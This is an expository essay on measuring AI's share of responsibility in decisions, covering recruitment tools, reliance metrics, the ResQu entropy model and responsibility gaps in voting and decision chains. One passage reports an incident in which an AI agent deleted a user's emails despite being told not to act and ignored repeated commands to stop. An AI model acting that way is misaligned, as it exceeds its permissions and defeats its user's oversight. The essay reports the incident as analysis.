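Waters and colleagues don't think one rule will suit every purpose, but they insist that comparisons between two systems are unlikely to mean much unless the same rule applies to both. Two companies might run identical hiring processes, yet one could report that AI made half its decisions because it counts clicks, while the other reports 90% because it counts applicants.

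### A municipal recruitment process

In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) studied a municipality that was considering a commercial AI recruitment tool. They interviewed staff and the tool's provider for more than ten hours and mapped how information would move through the process. For senior posts, a recruiter and a hiring manager each score every CV on a four-grade scale, then meet to agree on a shortlist. Personality tests, interviews and reference checks follow, and the hiring manager makes the final choice.

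The tool filters out candidates who fail a mandatory requirement, interviews the rest by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. Brännström and colleagues compare three ways the municipality could add it. The municipality could use the tool only to take in and filter applications. It could let the tool's scores replace the human scores but keep the shortlisting meeting. Or it could drop the meeting and send everyone above a threshold in the ranking straight to tests and interviews. The table shows who would settle the outcome for each group of unsuccessful candidates.

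| Candidates who | Intake only | AI scores, human meeting | AI ranking, no meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail a mandatory requirement | Automatic filter | Automatic filter | Automatic filter |
| Pass the filter but miss the shortlist | Humans, using their own scores | Humans, using the AI ranking | The AI ranking and a threshold |
| Reach the later stages but don't get the job | Humans | Humans | Humans |

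The software is identical in all three designs, and the hiring manager always makes the final choice, so a count by hires would show no difference between them. The designs differ only in who excluded the candidates who missed the shortlist.

Keeping the meeting preserves only part of the old human role. At present, people come to the meeting with opinions they formed while scoring the CVs. If the AI ranking replaces those scores, accepting it takes no effort, while overriding it means reading the detailed results for each candidate. Brännström and colleagues therefore expect more of the exclusions to reflect the AI's judgement. They also asked whether, under each design, the hiring manager could establish if they were in a position to take responsibility for the decision. The manager could do so in the intake-only design, but not for candidates below the threshold in the design with no meeting.

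Brännström and colleagues overstate the AI's role when they describe those candidates as excluded "on AI judgment alone". Somebody has to set the threshold, and the municipality and the provider jointly write the interview template, which determines the questions, scoring models and weights. The tool also sends a minority of candidates' answers to human evaluators, whose scores looked the same to the recruiter as the automatic ones. The provider had to disclose after the assessment which candidates humans had scored.

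The grain problem also arises within the tool. One can describe the tool as a single step, "AI assessment", or as filtering, interviewing and evaluating. The most detailed map has ten steps, of which AI performs six, the candidate three and a human evaluator one. Brännström and colleagues treat any step as divisible as long as there is more detail to add. They had no more detail to add about the scoring of free-text answers, possibly because the scoring model is opaque.

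The study examined designs on paper. The municipality had not yet installed the tool, so nobody knows how many candidates would fall into each group. Brännström also co-owns the firm that was paid to carry out the assessment.

### One instruction, many actions

People plan the stages of a recruitment process in advance, but an AI agent can take hundreds of unplanned actions after a single instruction. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes an incident in February 2026 in which a user asked an agent to review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act on its own. The agent lost that restriction when it compressed its record of the conversation. It then began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user shut the process down.

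Suppose an AI agent deletes 500 emails. From the log, we could count this as one human choice and 500 AI choices, or as one human choice with 500 consequences. Which count is better depends on what the user asked for. The second fits better if the user listed the emails to delete, and the first fits better if the user asked for a tidier inbox and the agent selected every email.

Saito and colleagues propose grading this difference on a five-level scale of goal-specification granularity, meaning how much a person fixed when setting up the system. An auditor can read the level from the instruction without knowing what the agent did. The researchers developed the scale for the law of armed conflict, to help decide whether civilians who launch autonomous cyberattacks take a direct part in hostilities, but it also fits an agent that works for a recruiter. The example instructions below are invented.

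| Level | What the person fixes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | "Email this rejection letter to applicant 21 at 17:00." |
| 2 | Target and kind of method | "Reject applicant 21 by email." |
| 3 | Target | "Let applicant 21 know that they're out." |
| 4 | A group that contains the targets | "Turn down the weakest applicants in this round." |
| 5 | A goal | "Find us a good accountant." |

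A choice doesn't become the machine's just because its effects are delayed or uncertain. Someone who lays a landmine doesn't know who will step on it, but has already decided what it will do. At level 5, the agent selects targets and methods after the person has left, using information the person may never have seen. If it passes parts of the job to other agents, Saito and colleagues also count the goals it sets for those agents as the system's choices.

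The levels show only rank, so level 4 is not twice level 2. A user can also disguise a level 5 instruction by splitting it into a series of requests that look narrower. And the scale leaves out anything that happens after launch, so an agent that asks permission before every deletion gets the same level as one that never asks. The inbox incident is rated level 5, although the user had told the agent not to act alone.

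Approvals therefore need their own measure. In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked Microsoft developers where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next one to three years. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers by the most autonomy the developer would accept for the task. AI crosses the action boundary when it goes from making suggestions to producing the work itself, and the decision-making boundary when human approval goes from required to optional.

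In 74% of the answers, developers would not let AI decide. In 10% they would let it decide if they could veto the result, and in 16% they would accept full automation. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less willing to let AI produce the work at all. One explained that approving code "puts my name on it". Feeling accountable made no clear difference to whether they would let AI decide. They were less willing to let it decide on tasks they identified with, and more willing on tasks that demanded a lot of mental effort. These are stated preferences from one company that is keen on AI, so they don't show what developers let agents do in practice.

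The decision-making boundary is still useful for dividing up an agent's run. Where approval is required, each approval is one human choice event that covers all the work since the last approval. If a developer approves changes to 40 files at once, that is one event, however many edits the agent made. Where approval is optional, the developer's silence counts as a human choice event only if there is a deadline, such as the end of a one-hour wait before the changes take effect.

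An auditor can then count the instruction, the approvals, and each action the agent takes that changes something outside itself, such as deleting a file, sending a message or paying a bill. The count excludes searches and discarded plans, for the same reason that Waters and colleagues usually count only outputs. The log should still include these steps, since an investigator may need them to explain a deletion.

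### Choosing a grain

The auditor should first use the complaint to decide whether to examine one applicant's case or all five rounds. A count of hires contains nothing about the applicant at rank 21, and finding a pattern across rounds takes more than one case. The auditor should then divide the process wherever the chooser or the option set changes, which separates the cutoff, the ranking, the recruiter's answers and the manager's pick.

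A way of dividing decisions is useful only if the records are detailed enough to support it. Woolley, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Categorising Human-AI Interactions in Clinical Trials*, had two human reviewers and six language models classify 15 clinical trials from their entries in a public registry. Nearly all of them agreed on whether AI served as a tool, but mean agreement was 4.1 out of 8 on whether humans oversaw the AI's actions and 4.9 on whether the human made a judgement before seeing the AI's. An auditor needs both facts to establish who chose what. In one trial, patients received personalised exercises after a device assessed their walk, and nurses removed any that were unsuitable. The entry didn't make clear whether the nurses or the AI had picked the exercises. However, the sample deliberately included difficult cases, and Woolley and colleagues didn't use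 linked publications.

For this reason, it is safer to record more detail than the report will use. An auditor can combine 20 answers into one shortlist, but can't recover the 20 answers from the shortlist. The rule for combining answers should treat people and software alike. Given what Ulatowski found, the auditor should settle that rule before learning whether the outcome was bad.

A sceptic can object that this is arbitrary. If AI's share of one hiring round can range from zero to 98%, the figure seems to depend more on the auditor than on the company, and companies will publish whichever figure suits them.

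AI made none of the hires, and the ranking and cutoff settled 90% of the applicants' outcomes. Both statements are true, and they seem to conflict only when someone shortens them to "AI's share" without saying whether that means a share of hires or of outcomes. Nobody read the application at rank 21, however finely the process is divided into decisions. A specific complaint also limits how the process can be divided, as the applicant's case shows.

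The objection does show that some processes have no single correct figure for AI's share. Two careful auditors examining the same complaint could still disagree about whether to count the cutoff as one decision or as 180, and no further fact about the company would settle it. They can report both counts and check which conclusions hold under each. "A human chose the person who got the job" holds under both. "Humans made the decisions in this process" is true for hires but not for most applicants, so the company shouldn't use it to answer the people it turned down.

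## Measuring how far AI shaped a single choice

The recruiter in the hiring example gives 20 answers in each of five rounds, or 100 in total. Counting choice events attributes all 100 to the recruiter, who pressed the buttons. But the software made a recommendation about every candidate, and a recruiter who copied the recommendations would get the same count as one who ignored them. The auditor needs a way to measure how much the recommendations affected the answers.

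Suppose the company changes the screen so that the recruiter answers twice, once before the recommendation appears and once after. The second answer is final. Over the five rounds, the software recommends interviewing 50 of the 100 shortlisted candidates. The recruiter's first answer disagrees with the software about 40 candidates. On seeing the recommendations, the recruiter switches on 30 of these and overrides the software on the other 10, and never abandons an answer that the software agreed with. If the disagreements split evenly between the two kinds of recommendation, the record looks like this:

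| | Software recommends interview | Software recommends rejection |
|---|---|---|
| First answer: interview | 30 | 20 |
| First answer: reject | 20 | 30 |
| Final answer: interview | 45 | 5 |
| Final answer: reject | 5 | 45 |

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The agreement rate is the share of final choices that match the advice, here 90%. The override rate is the remaining 10%. An auditor can calculate both from the recommendations and the final choices, without knowing what the recruiter thought before seeing the advice.

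Agreement rates are therefore easy to misread. The recruiter had agreed with the software on 60 candidates before seeing any advice, and the agreement rate counts these together with the 30 on whom the recruiter switched to match the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, warns that agreement alone doesn't show whether people relied on the AI or would have made the same choice anyway.

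The switch fraction deals with this by counting how often people change their first answer to match the advice, so it requires a record of that first answer. Raees and Papangelis describe it as a share of all decisions, which gives 30% here. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) uses the share of initial disagreements, which gives 75% (30 of 40). A company that wanted to play down the software's influence would presumably report the 30%.

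It isn't always obvious what counts as following an AI's advice. In the *Personalized to Persuade* experiment, people decided whether to approve a budget, talked to an AI assistant and then decided again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but never recommended a decision. The researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following the assistant's advice.

The invented recruiter switches much more readily than most people do in experiments. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41,800 choices from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They switched to its answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, or a little under 30% of all disagreements.

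If people give numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far someone moves toward the AI's number:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{AI's answer} - \text{first answer}}$$

If the recruiter first scores a candidate at 60, the software gives 80, and the recruiter settles on 75, the weight of advice is 0.75. The measure is undefined when the recruiter's first answer equals the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that, unlike the switch fraction, it works for numerical estimates. For yes-or-no answers, it can only be 0 or 1 in each disagreement, so its average is again the 75% switch fraction.

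Asking for a first answer means doing part of the work twice, and people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. People also sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice, so saying that advice changed 30% of the recruiter's final choices assumes that none of the 30 switches would have happened anyway.

An auditor can avoid these problems by comparing choices made with AI advice to similar choices made without it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The company could similarly hide the software's recommendations for a random half of the candidates. If the recruiter agreed with 60% of the hidden recommendations and 90% of the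 visible ones, showing them would have raised agreement by 30 percentage points. But this is only an average effect, so it can't show whether a particular candidate lost an interview because of the recommendation, whereas a first answer is at least some evidence about that candidate.

### The ResQu model

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a single number for the human's share of causal responsibility. Douer and Meyer worry that an organisation can give someone full formal responsibility for what a system does but little influence over it.

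The model describes a human and a machine that each gather information, analyse it and select an action. The system then carries out one action, $Z$, which may depend on both selections. To measure the human's share, Douer and Meyer use entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z)\log_2 p(z)$$

The entropy of a fair coin toss is one bit, and the entropy of a coin that always lands heads is zero. Conditional entropy, written $H(Z \mid Y)$, is the average uncertainty about $Z$ that remains for someone who knows $Y$. The human's share of responsibility is

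$$\text{Resp}(Z) = \frac{H(Z \mid Y_1, \ldots, Y_m, Y_a, Y_s)}{H(Z)}$$

Here $Y_1, \ldots, Y_m$ are the machine's measurements, $Y_a$ is its analysis of them, expressed as probabilities for the possible states of the world, and $Y_s$ is the action it selected. The denominator is the total uncertainty about what the system will do. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once all these variables are known. Douer and Meyer assume that the system adds no noise of its own, so they attribute the remaining uncertainty to the human. The share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them.

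The formula becomes simpler when a machine makes a yes-or-no recommendation $Y$ and a human makes the final choice $X$:

$$\text{Resp}(X) = \frac{H(X \mid Y)}{H(X)} = \frac{H(X,Y) - H(Y)}{H(X)}$$

This is one minus Theil's uncertainty coefficient, a standard statistic for how well one variable predicts another.

In the hiring example, the recruiter interviews half of the shortlisted candidates, so $H(X)$ is one bit. Whichever recommendation the software makes, the recruiter follows it 90% of the time, so

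$$H(X \mid Y) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$$

The human's share is therefore about 0.47. This doesn't mean the recruiter made 47 of the 100 choices, because entropy rises steeply with the first few departures from a rule. An override rate of 1% would give a share of 0.08, and a rate of 50% would give 1.

The 0.47 also depends on what the auditor knows about the software. The full formula conditions on the software's measurements and analysis as well as its recommendations, and this information can only lower the human's share. If the recruiter overrode the software on exactly the ten candidates whose scores were closest to its threshold, an auditor who knew the scores could predict every answer. The human's share would then be zero, even though the recruiter's final answers would be the same.

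Douer and Meyer also assume that the human's and the machine's behavior is stable over time. Suppose the recruiter makes all ten overrides in the first round, five in each direction, and follows every recommendation afterward. The human's share is 1 in the first round and 0 in the other four, which averages 0.2, but pooling the five rounds still gives 0.47. An auditor should therefore calculate the share for each round before combining them, although the 20 answers in each round are too few for a precise estimate.

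Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system that classifies what it detects as a target or not, with a human who decides whether to attack. They measure the human's and the machine's abilities by detection sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for targets and non-targets. If both have the same goals and the human uses the machine's classifications rationally, the human's share falls below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the human's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple, even though the human always has the final word. Because the model ignores timing, the share is the same whether the human must approve each attack or can only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee that the human contributes much.

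### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

These figures describe an ideally rational human. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how well the model predicts what people actually do. They had 60 students at Tel Aviv University play factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it represented a good item or a defective one. Defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed a classification system's verdict. Students gained one point for each correct answer, lost one point for rejecting a good item, and lost two points for accepting a defective one.

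Half of the students had an easy task, in which good and defective items differed clearly in length, and half had a hard task, in which the lengths overlapped a lot. Every student did 100 trials with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, which was right 87% of the time. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly for learning. Douer and Meyer then compared the share that the model predicted for a rational person with the share they calculated from the students' choices. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

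| Task | System | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model was close in two of the four conditions but badly wrong about students who had the hard task and the strong system. They contributed 46% when a rational person would have contributed 12%. They overestimated their own ability, and because a larger human share meant worse decisions in this condition, they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light.

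A second experiment gave 30 students the hard task with two strong systems. One weighed mistakes as the students did. The other rarely missed a defective item but wrongly flagged 65% of the good ones. The model predicts that people should rely much less on a system whose priorities differ from their own, even if it is better than they are at telling good items from bad. The students did rely less on the overcautious system. Their measured share was 85% with that system, against a prediction of 73%, and 43% with the system that shared their priorities, against a prediction of 12%.

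Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the correlation between the average predicted and measured shares was 0.98. This shows that the two rose and fell together, but two of the six predictions were still more than 30 percentage points too low.

How much the students felt they had contributed also closely followed the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. But this feeling seemed to depend more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. A recruiter who overrates the hiring software might underestimate their own part in the results. The questions were about contribution, such as whether the students could have done as well without the system, so the answers don't show how much blame they would have accepted for a mistake.

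### Random overrides and independent agreement

Three measures of the hiring record give different figures because they involve different comparisons. The final answers match the recommendations in 90% of cases. Advice changed 30% of the answers between the recruiter's first and final versions. The recruiter's share under ResQu is 0.47, which measures how much uncertainty about the final answers remains once the recommendations are known.

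A second recruiter might read every application, never look at the recommendations and happen to agree with 90 of the 100, with five disagreements in each direction. The agreement rate would still be 90% and the human's share would still be 0.47, even though the software changed none of the decisions. If this recruiter had agreed with all 100 recommendations, the human's share would have been zero, the same as for a recruiter who copied every recommendation.

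Suppose a third recruiter follows the software except on ten candidates chosen at random, again five in each direction. This recruiter also gets 90% and 0.47. The random overrides are a causal contribution, since five people lose an interview because of them. But Douer and Meyer also want to use their measure to judge whether human involvement is meaningful, and most people wouldn't call random overrides meaningful involvement.

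If a recruiter always does the opposite of what the software recommends, the override rate is 100%, but the human's share is zero because anyone who knows the recommendations can predict every answer.

To distinguish independent agreement from deference, the auditor needs to know what the recruiter would have chosen without the advice. The recruiters' first answers provide some evidence. The original recruiter disagreed with the advice about 40 candidates and changed their answer on 30, while the second recruiter would have disagreed about ten and changed none. Hiding a random half of the recommendations would also reveal the difference, because the second recruiter would agree with the hidden ones as often as with the visible ones.

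People often make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its answer. Berger and colleagues took cases in which one person had disagreed with the AI and looked at what a second person chose without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, the second person made the same choice as the AI 53% of the time. An investigator who saw only the matching mistakes might have blamed them on blind trust in the AI.

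Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people AI advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. An auditor could also see in which cases the AI's judgement made a difference. But the procedure requires a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. In the hiring example, a second recruiter would have to review 40 candidates.

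To judge whether overrides are any good, the auditor needs to know who was right, which first answers don't show. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes corrective overrides, in which a person rejects wrong advice, from detrimental ones, in which a person rejects correct advice. Some of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review combine first answers with knowledge of who was right to measure how often people switch when they are wrong and the AI is right, and how often they keep their answer when they are right and the AI is wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, people switched in 34% of the first kind of case and kept their answer in 80% of the second. They were much better at resisting bad advice than at accepting good advice, perhaps simply because they seldom changed their minds.

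*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how often someone follows the AI from how well they can tell one case from another. Two recruiters could each override 10% of the software's recommendations, one for candidates it had rated wrongly and the other at random.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city who saw an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant and often overrode it. To measure the quality of the overrides, the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Otherwise, a stricter judge might seem better at predicting misconduct only because they released fewer people.

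About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the override rate alone would not have shown which judges were better.

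Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a new crime if released, and hiring has the same problem of unobserved outcomes. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so stricter and more lenient judges saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate the missing outcomes for detained defendants.

The recruiter interviews 50 candidates, the same number as the software recommended, so the auditor can compare their choices directly at equal rates. The comparison is between the five candidates the recruiter added and the five the recruiter dropped. If the added candidates were no better on average, choosing five of the ten at random would have worked as well. But the company never interviewed the five who were dropped, and five candidates on each side are far too few to show a reliable difference. The company could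 learn more by interviewing every candidate on whom the recruiter and the software disagree until it has a few hundred cases.

### Judging one past event

An average over 100 answers gives little information about any one of them. If someone dismisses a warning and a disaster follows, an investigator wants to know how responsible that person was on that occasion. Entropy doesn't help here, because a single event doesn't show how often the person would have acted differently.

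*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) keeps the original formula for repeated use of a system and adds two measures for a single event. Both are for cases in which the human selected the action. If the system acted alone, as when a car brakes automatically, the paper sets the human's contribution at zero.

One of the new measures is the human's share of the information behind the decision. It involves three estimates of how likely each state of the world was. One uses only the system's information, another uses only what the human observed, and the combined estimate, $x_a$, uses both in the best possible way. Write $d_S$ for the distance from the combined estimate to the system's, and $d_H$ for its distance to the human's. The human's share is

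$$\text{share of information} = \frac{d_S}{d_S + d_H}$$

Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which measure how different two probability distributions are. The share is 0 if the combined estimate matches the system's, because the human's own observations then added nothing, and 1 if it matches the human's.

The other measure is the "reasonability" of the action. It compares the expected value $U$ of the chosen action $x_s$ with that of the best available action $x_s^*$:

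$$\text{Rsnble}(x_s) = \frac{e^{U(x_s \mid x_a)}}{e^{U(x_s^* \mid x_a)}}$$

The best action scores 1, and clearly worse actions score close to 0.

In Douer and Meyer's example, an alarm system warns of an event that occurs 20% of the time. Based on the alarm alone, the probability that the event is real is 72%. Based only on the evidence the human has seen, it is 1%. Combining the two gives 8%. The human dismisses the alarm, but the event turns out to be real, and the loss is 20 points.

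The combined estimate is much closer to the human's than to the alarm's, so the human's share of the information is 79%. Dismissing the alarm had an expected value of 7.6 points, compared with −8.4 for acting on it, so the human's decision to dismiss it gets the full reasonability score of 1. The decision still turned out badly, as such decisions would about 8% of the time.

This separates causal contribution from fault better than the original formula does, but it requires probabilities and payoffs that the company in the hiring example doesn't have. The information share also assumes that the human combined the evidence perfectly. Someone who dismissed the alarm without looking at the evidence available to them would still get 79%.

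The reasonability score also changes with the units the investigator uses for gains and losses. In another of Douer and Meyer's cases, two actions have nearly the same expected value, and the slightly worse one scores 78%. If the investigator multiplied every payoff by ten, as when converting euros into ten-cent coins, the same action would score about 9%, even though choosing it would be no less reasonable. An investigator can safely use the score to identify the best action, but intermediate values mean little unless everyone has agreed on a scale.

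Both measures also treat the human's ability as fixed. *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) models decisions during which that ability can change. In their model, automation has a major influence only when it is very accurate and the human is not. Fatigue can therefore change the human's share of responsibility considerably, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". If this is right, a recruiter's answers at the start and end of a long afternoon may need to be measured separately.

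### What recommendations reveal on their own

Companies often have records of an AI system's recommendations but not of first answers, outcomes or payoffs. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) works out what someone could infer about an AI system from its recommendations alone.

They suppose that the system has a fixed ranking of all the options but may misread the list it receives. It may overlook some options or consider others that aren't on the list. If $S$ is the list, the system replaces it with its own interpretation, $I(S)$, and recommends whichever option in $I(S)$ ranks highest. An observer sees the list and the recommendation but not the interpretation or the ranking. The model's only restriction on misreading is that adding options to a list never removes anything from the interpretation:

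$$S \subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; I(S) \subseteq I(T)$$

Suppose the software recommends Ben from a list of Ana and Ben, but recommends Ana when Carl is added. Economists would normally call this inconsistent, because Ana was available both times. Kops and Tsakas can explain it by supposing that the software did not consider Ana on the shorter list. It must have considered Ben there, since it recommended him, and so must have considered him on the longer list too. It recommended Ana from that list anyway, so it ranks Ana above Ben.

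The two recommendations don't show where Carl ranks. The software may have ranked him last, or ranked him first and overlooked him. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations fit their model exactly when the rankings inferred in this way never form a circle. But more than one ranking usually fits, so a system's recommendations could match what a company wants on every list even if the system's underlying ranking differs from the company's.

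An observer can recover the whole ranking under the stronger assumption that the system's interpretation of one list contains its interpretation of another only if the first list contains the second. The observer can then learn how the system interprets each option by giving it a list containing only that option. Even so, the system may be unreliable. Kops and Tsakas describe one that consistently mistakes $x$ for $y$, $y$ for $z$ and $z$ for $x$. An observer could work out its ranking and all its misreadings, but the system would still sometimes recommend options that weren't on the list.

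These results concern only the AI system. To measure how its recommendations affected the recruiter, the auditor still needs the recruiter's first answers or choices made without advice. The proofs also assume that the observer knows the recommendation for every possible list. Twenty candidates can form more than a million lists, but the hiring record has only one per round. To find out what the software favours, an auditor will learn more by running it again on altered lists, for example by removing the top candidate and seeing whom it recommends instead.

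## Responsibility across a chain of choices

A recruiter can judge an applicant independently and still have no power over whether the applicant gets the job, because the software has already excluded them or the manager will hire somebody else. Measuring how much a recommendation affected the recruiter's answer doesn't show whether the recruiter could change the outcome. To assign responsibility for the final outcome, an investigator has to work out what each party could have done to change it, given what the others could do.

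One method is to draw the process as a tree. The tree begins at the first choice point, and each option leads either to another choice point or to a final outcome. The actual course of events is one path through the tree.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses such trees to define counterfactual responsibility. It relies on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt worded the principle this way in 1969, to argue against it. Under the paper's definition, a party is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if, at some choice point on the path taken, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did.

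To find these choice points, one works backwards from the outcomes. Let $\text{win}_a(o)$ be the set of points from which party $a$ can guarantee outcome $o$. It contains every end point where the outcome is $o$. It also contains a choice point $v$ if $a$ has an option $d$ there such that

$$\text{Next}^a_d(v) \subseteq \text{win}_a(o)$$

where $\text{Next}^a_d(v)$ is the set of points that could follow once $a$ takes option $d$. If there are only two possible outcomes, a party is responsible for one of them when the path passes through a point from which that party could have guaranteed the other.

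In the hiring process, the software passes or excludes an applicant, the recruiter then interviews or rejects them, and the manager hires or rejects them. If the manager rejects the applicant after an interview, only the manager is responsible, because only the manager could have guaranteed the job. If the manager hires the applicant, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented the hire. If the software excludes the applicant, nobody is responsible. The recruiter and the manager never got to choose, and even if the software had passed the applicant on, either of them might still have rejected the applicant.

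*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a gap with the same structure in American clemency procedures. In many states, a prisoner's petition to stop an execution needs the support of a clemency board and then the governor. If the board refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the board can say that the governor might have refused anyway.

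The result changes if the applicant at rank 21 complains that nobody read their application, rather than that they didn't get the job. The software could have prevented this by ranking the applicant in the top 20, and the person who set the cutoff at 20 could have prevented it by choosing 200, so both are counterfactually responsible. This doesn't make it appropriate to blame the software, and Jiang and Naumov suggest that for now its owners and manufacturers should probably bear the moral and legal responsibility for what it does.

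### A unanimous panel

Suppose the company now has a panel decide on each interviewed candidate. The AI system, the recruiter and the manager vote at the same time, and the majority wins. They reject a candidate 3 to 0. If any one of them had voted the other way, the candidate would still have lost 2 to 1, so there is a responsibility gap.

Naumov and Tao's definition also leaves a gap when the vote is 2 to 1 to reject a candidate. Neither of the two who voted to reject had a strategy that would have prevented the rejection however the others voted, and in a simultaneous vote they couldn't know how the others would vote. Under the definition, then, nobody is responsible. That seems odd, because given how the others actually voted, either rejecting voter could have changed the result by switching.

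Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a less strict measure. They define a party's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that party's choice. If no set of changes would do this, the degree is 0.

In the 3–0 rejection, switching only the recruiter's vote would not change the result, so $N$ is not 0. If the manager had voted to accept, the result would have been 2–1, and switching the recruiter's vote would have reversed it. One change is enough, so $N = 1$ and the recruiter's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to the manager and to the AI system. In a 2–1 rejection, switching either of the two votes to reject would reverse the result, so those two voters have degree 1 and the one who voted to accept has degree 0. In Chockler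 and Halpern's example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one voter's switch could change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

These numbers add up to 1.5 for the 3–0 rejection and 2 for the 2–1 rejection, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The voters join a group one at a time, in every possible order. Each voter's share is the average amount by which their actual vote raises the guaranteed probability of rejection, assuming that everyone outside the group tries to prevent it. In the 3–0 case, the first vote guarantees nothing, the second guarantees rejection, and the third adds nothing. Each voter comes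 second in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3.

| Result | Counterfactually responsible | Chockler and Halpern's degree | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected 3–0 | Nobody | 1/2 for each voter | 1/3 for each voter |
| Rejected 2–1 | Nobody | 1 for each vote to reject | 1/2 for each vote to reject |

Mu and Najib's method also accounts for what each party could have done. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. Braking would have stopped one car with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.4. Even if both had braked, they would still have crashed with probability 0.12, so the cars share only 0.88 of the responsibility. The car with the better chance of stopping gets 0.64 and the other gets 0.24.

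Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility depends on which events the investigator includes in the model. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2, and Billy's throw also counts as a cause. If the model also contains whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy's degree rises to 1 and Billy's falls to 0. Adding detail can therefore change who is responsible as well as how many choices are counted.

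People's judgements partly match this measure. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum showed 208 people how members of three- or five-person committees had voted. Participants rated voters as more responsible the closer their votes were to deciding the result. They also gave higher ratings when a vote was unexpected, such as a vote against the voter's own party, although the measure does not take this into account.

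### When somebody is always responsible

Naumov and Tao prove that, for a process with two possible outcomes and perfect information, there is only one way to design it so that it leaves no responsibility gaps. Perfect information means that everyone knows which choice point they have reached, though they may choose simultaneously at that point.

They prove that a process has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path through it includes a choice point where a party, the dictator, can guarantee either outcome. Different paths can have different dictators, so the parties in effect choose who will decide.

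An elected dictatorship has no responsibility gap because, whatever the outcome, someone on the path to it could have guaranteed the opposite.

For the other direction, suppose that somebody is responsible at the end of every path. Follow any path to the first choice point where some party, say the manager, can guarantee one outcome, say hiring. If the manager can't also guarantee rejection there, nobody can, because the manager could block anyone else who tried. The manager can then keep making choices that guarantee hiring, while the others happen to make choices that never let the manager guarantee rejection. That path ends in hiring, and nobody on it ever had the power to prevent this, so nobody is responsible. This contradicts the assumption, so the manager must have been able to guarantee both outcomes.

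The company could close the gap by letting the manager overrule the panel. If the manager could only break ties between the AI system and the recruiter, the manager would be responsible when the two disagreed, but there would still be a gap whenever they agreed. Naumov and Tao describe the same problem in a two-member senate where the vice president breaks ties.

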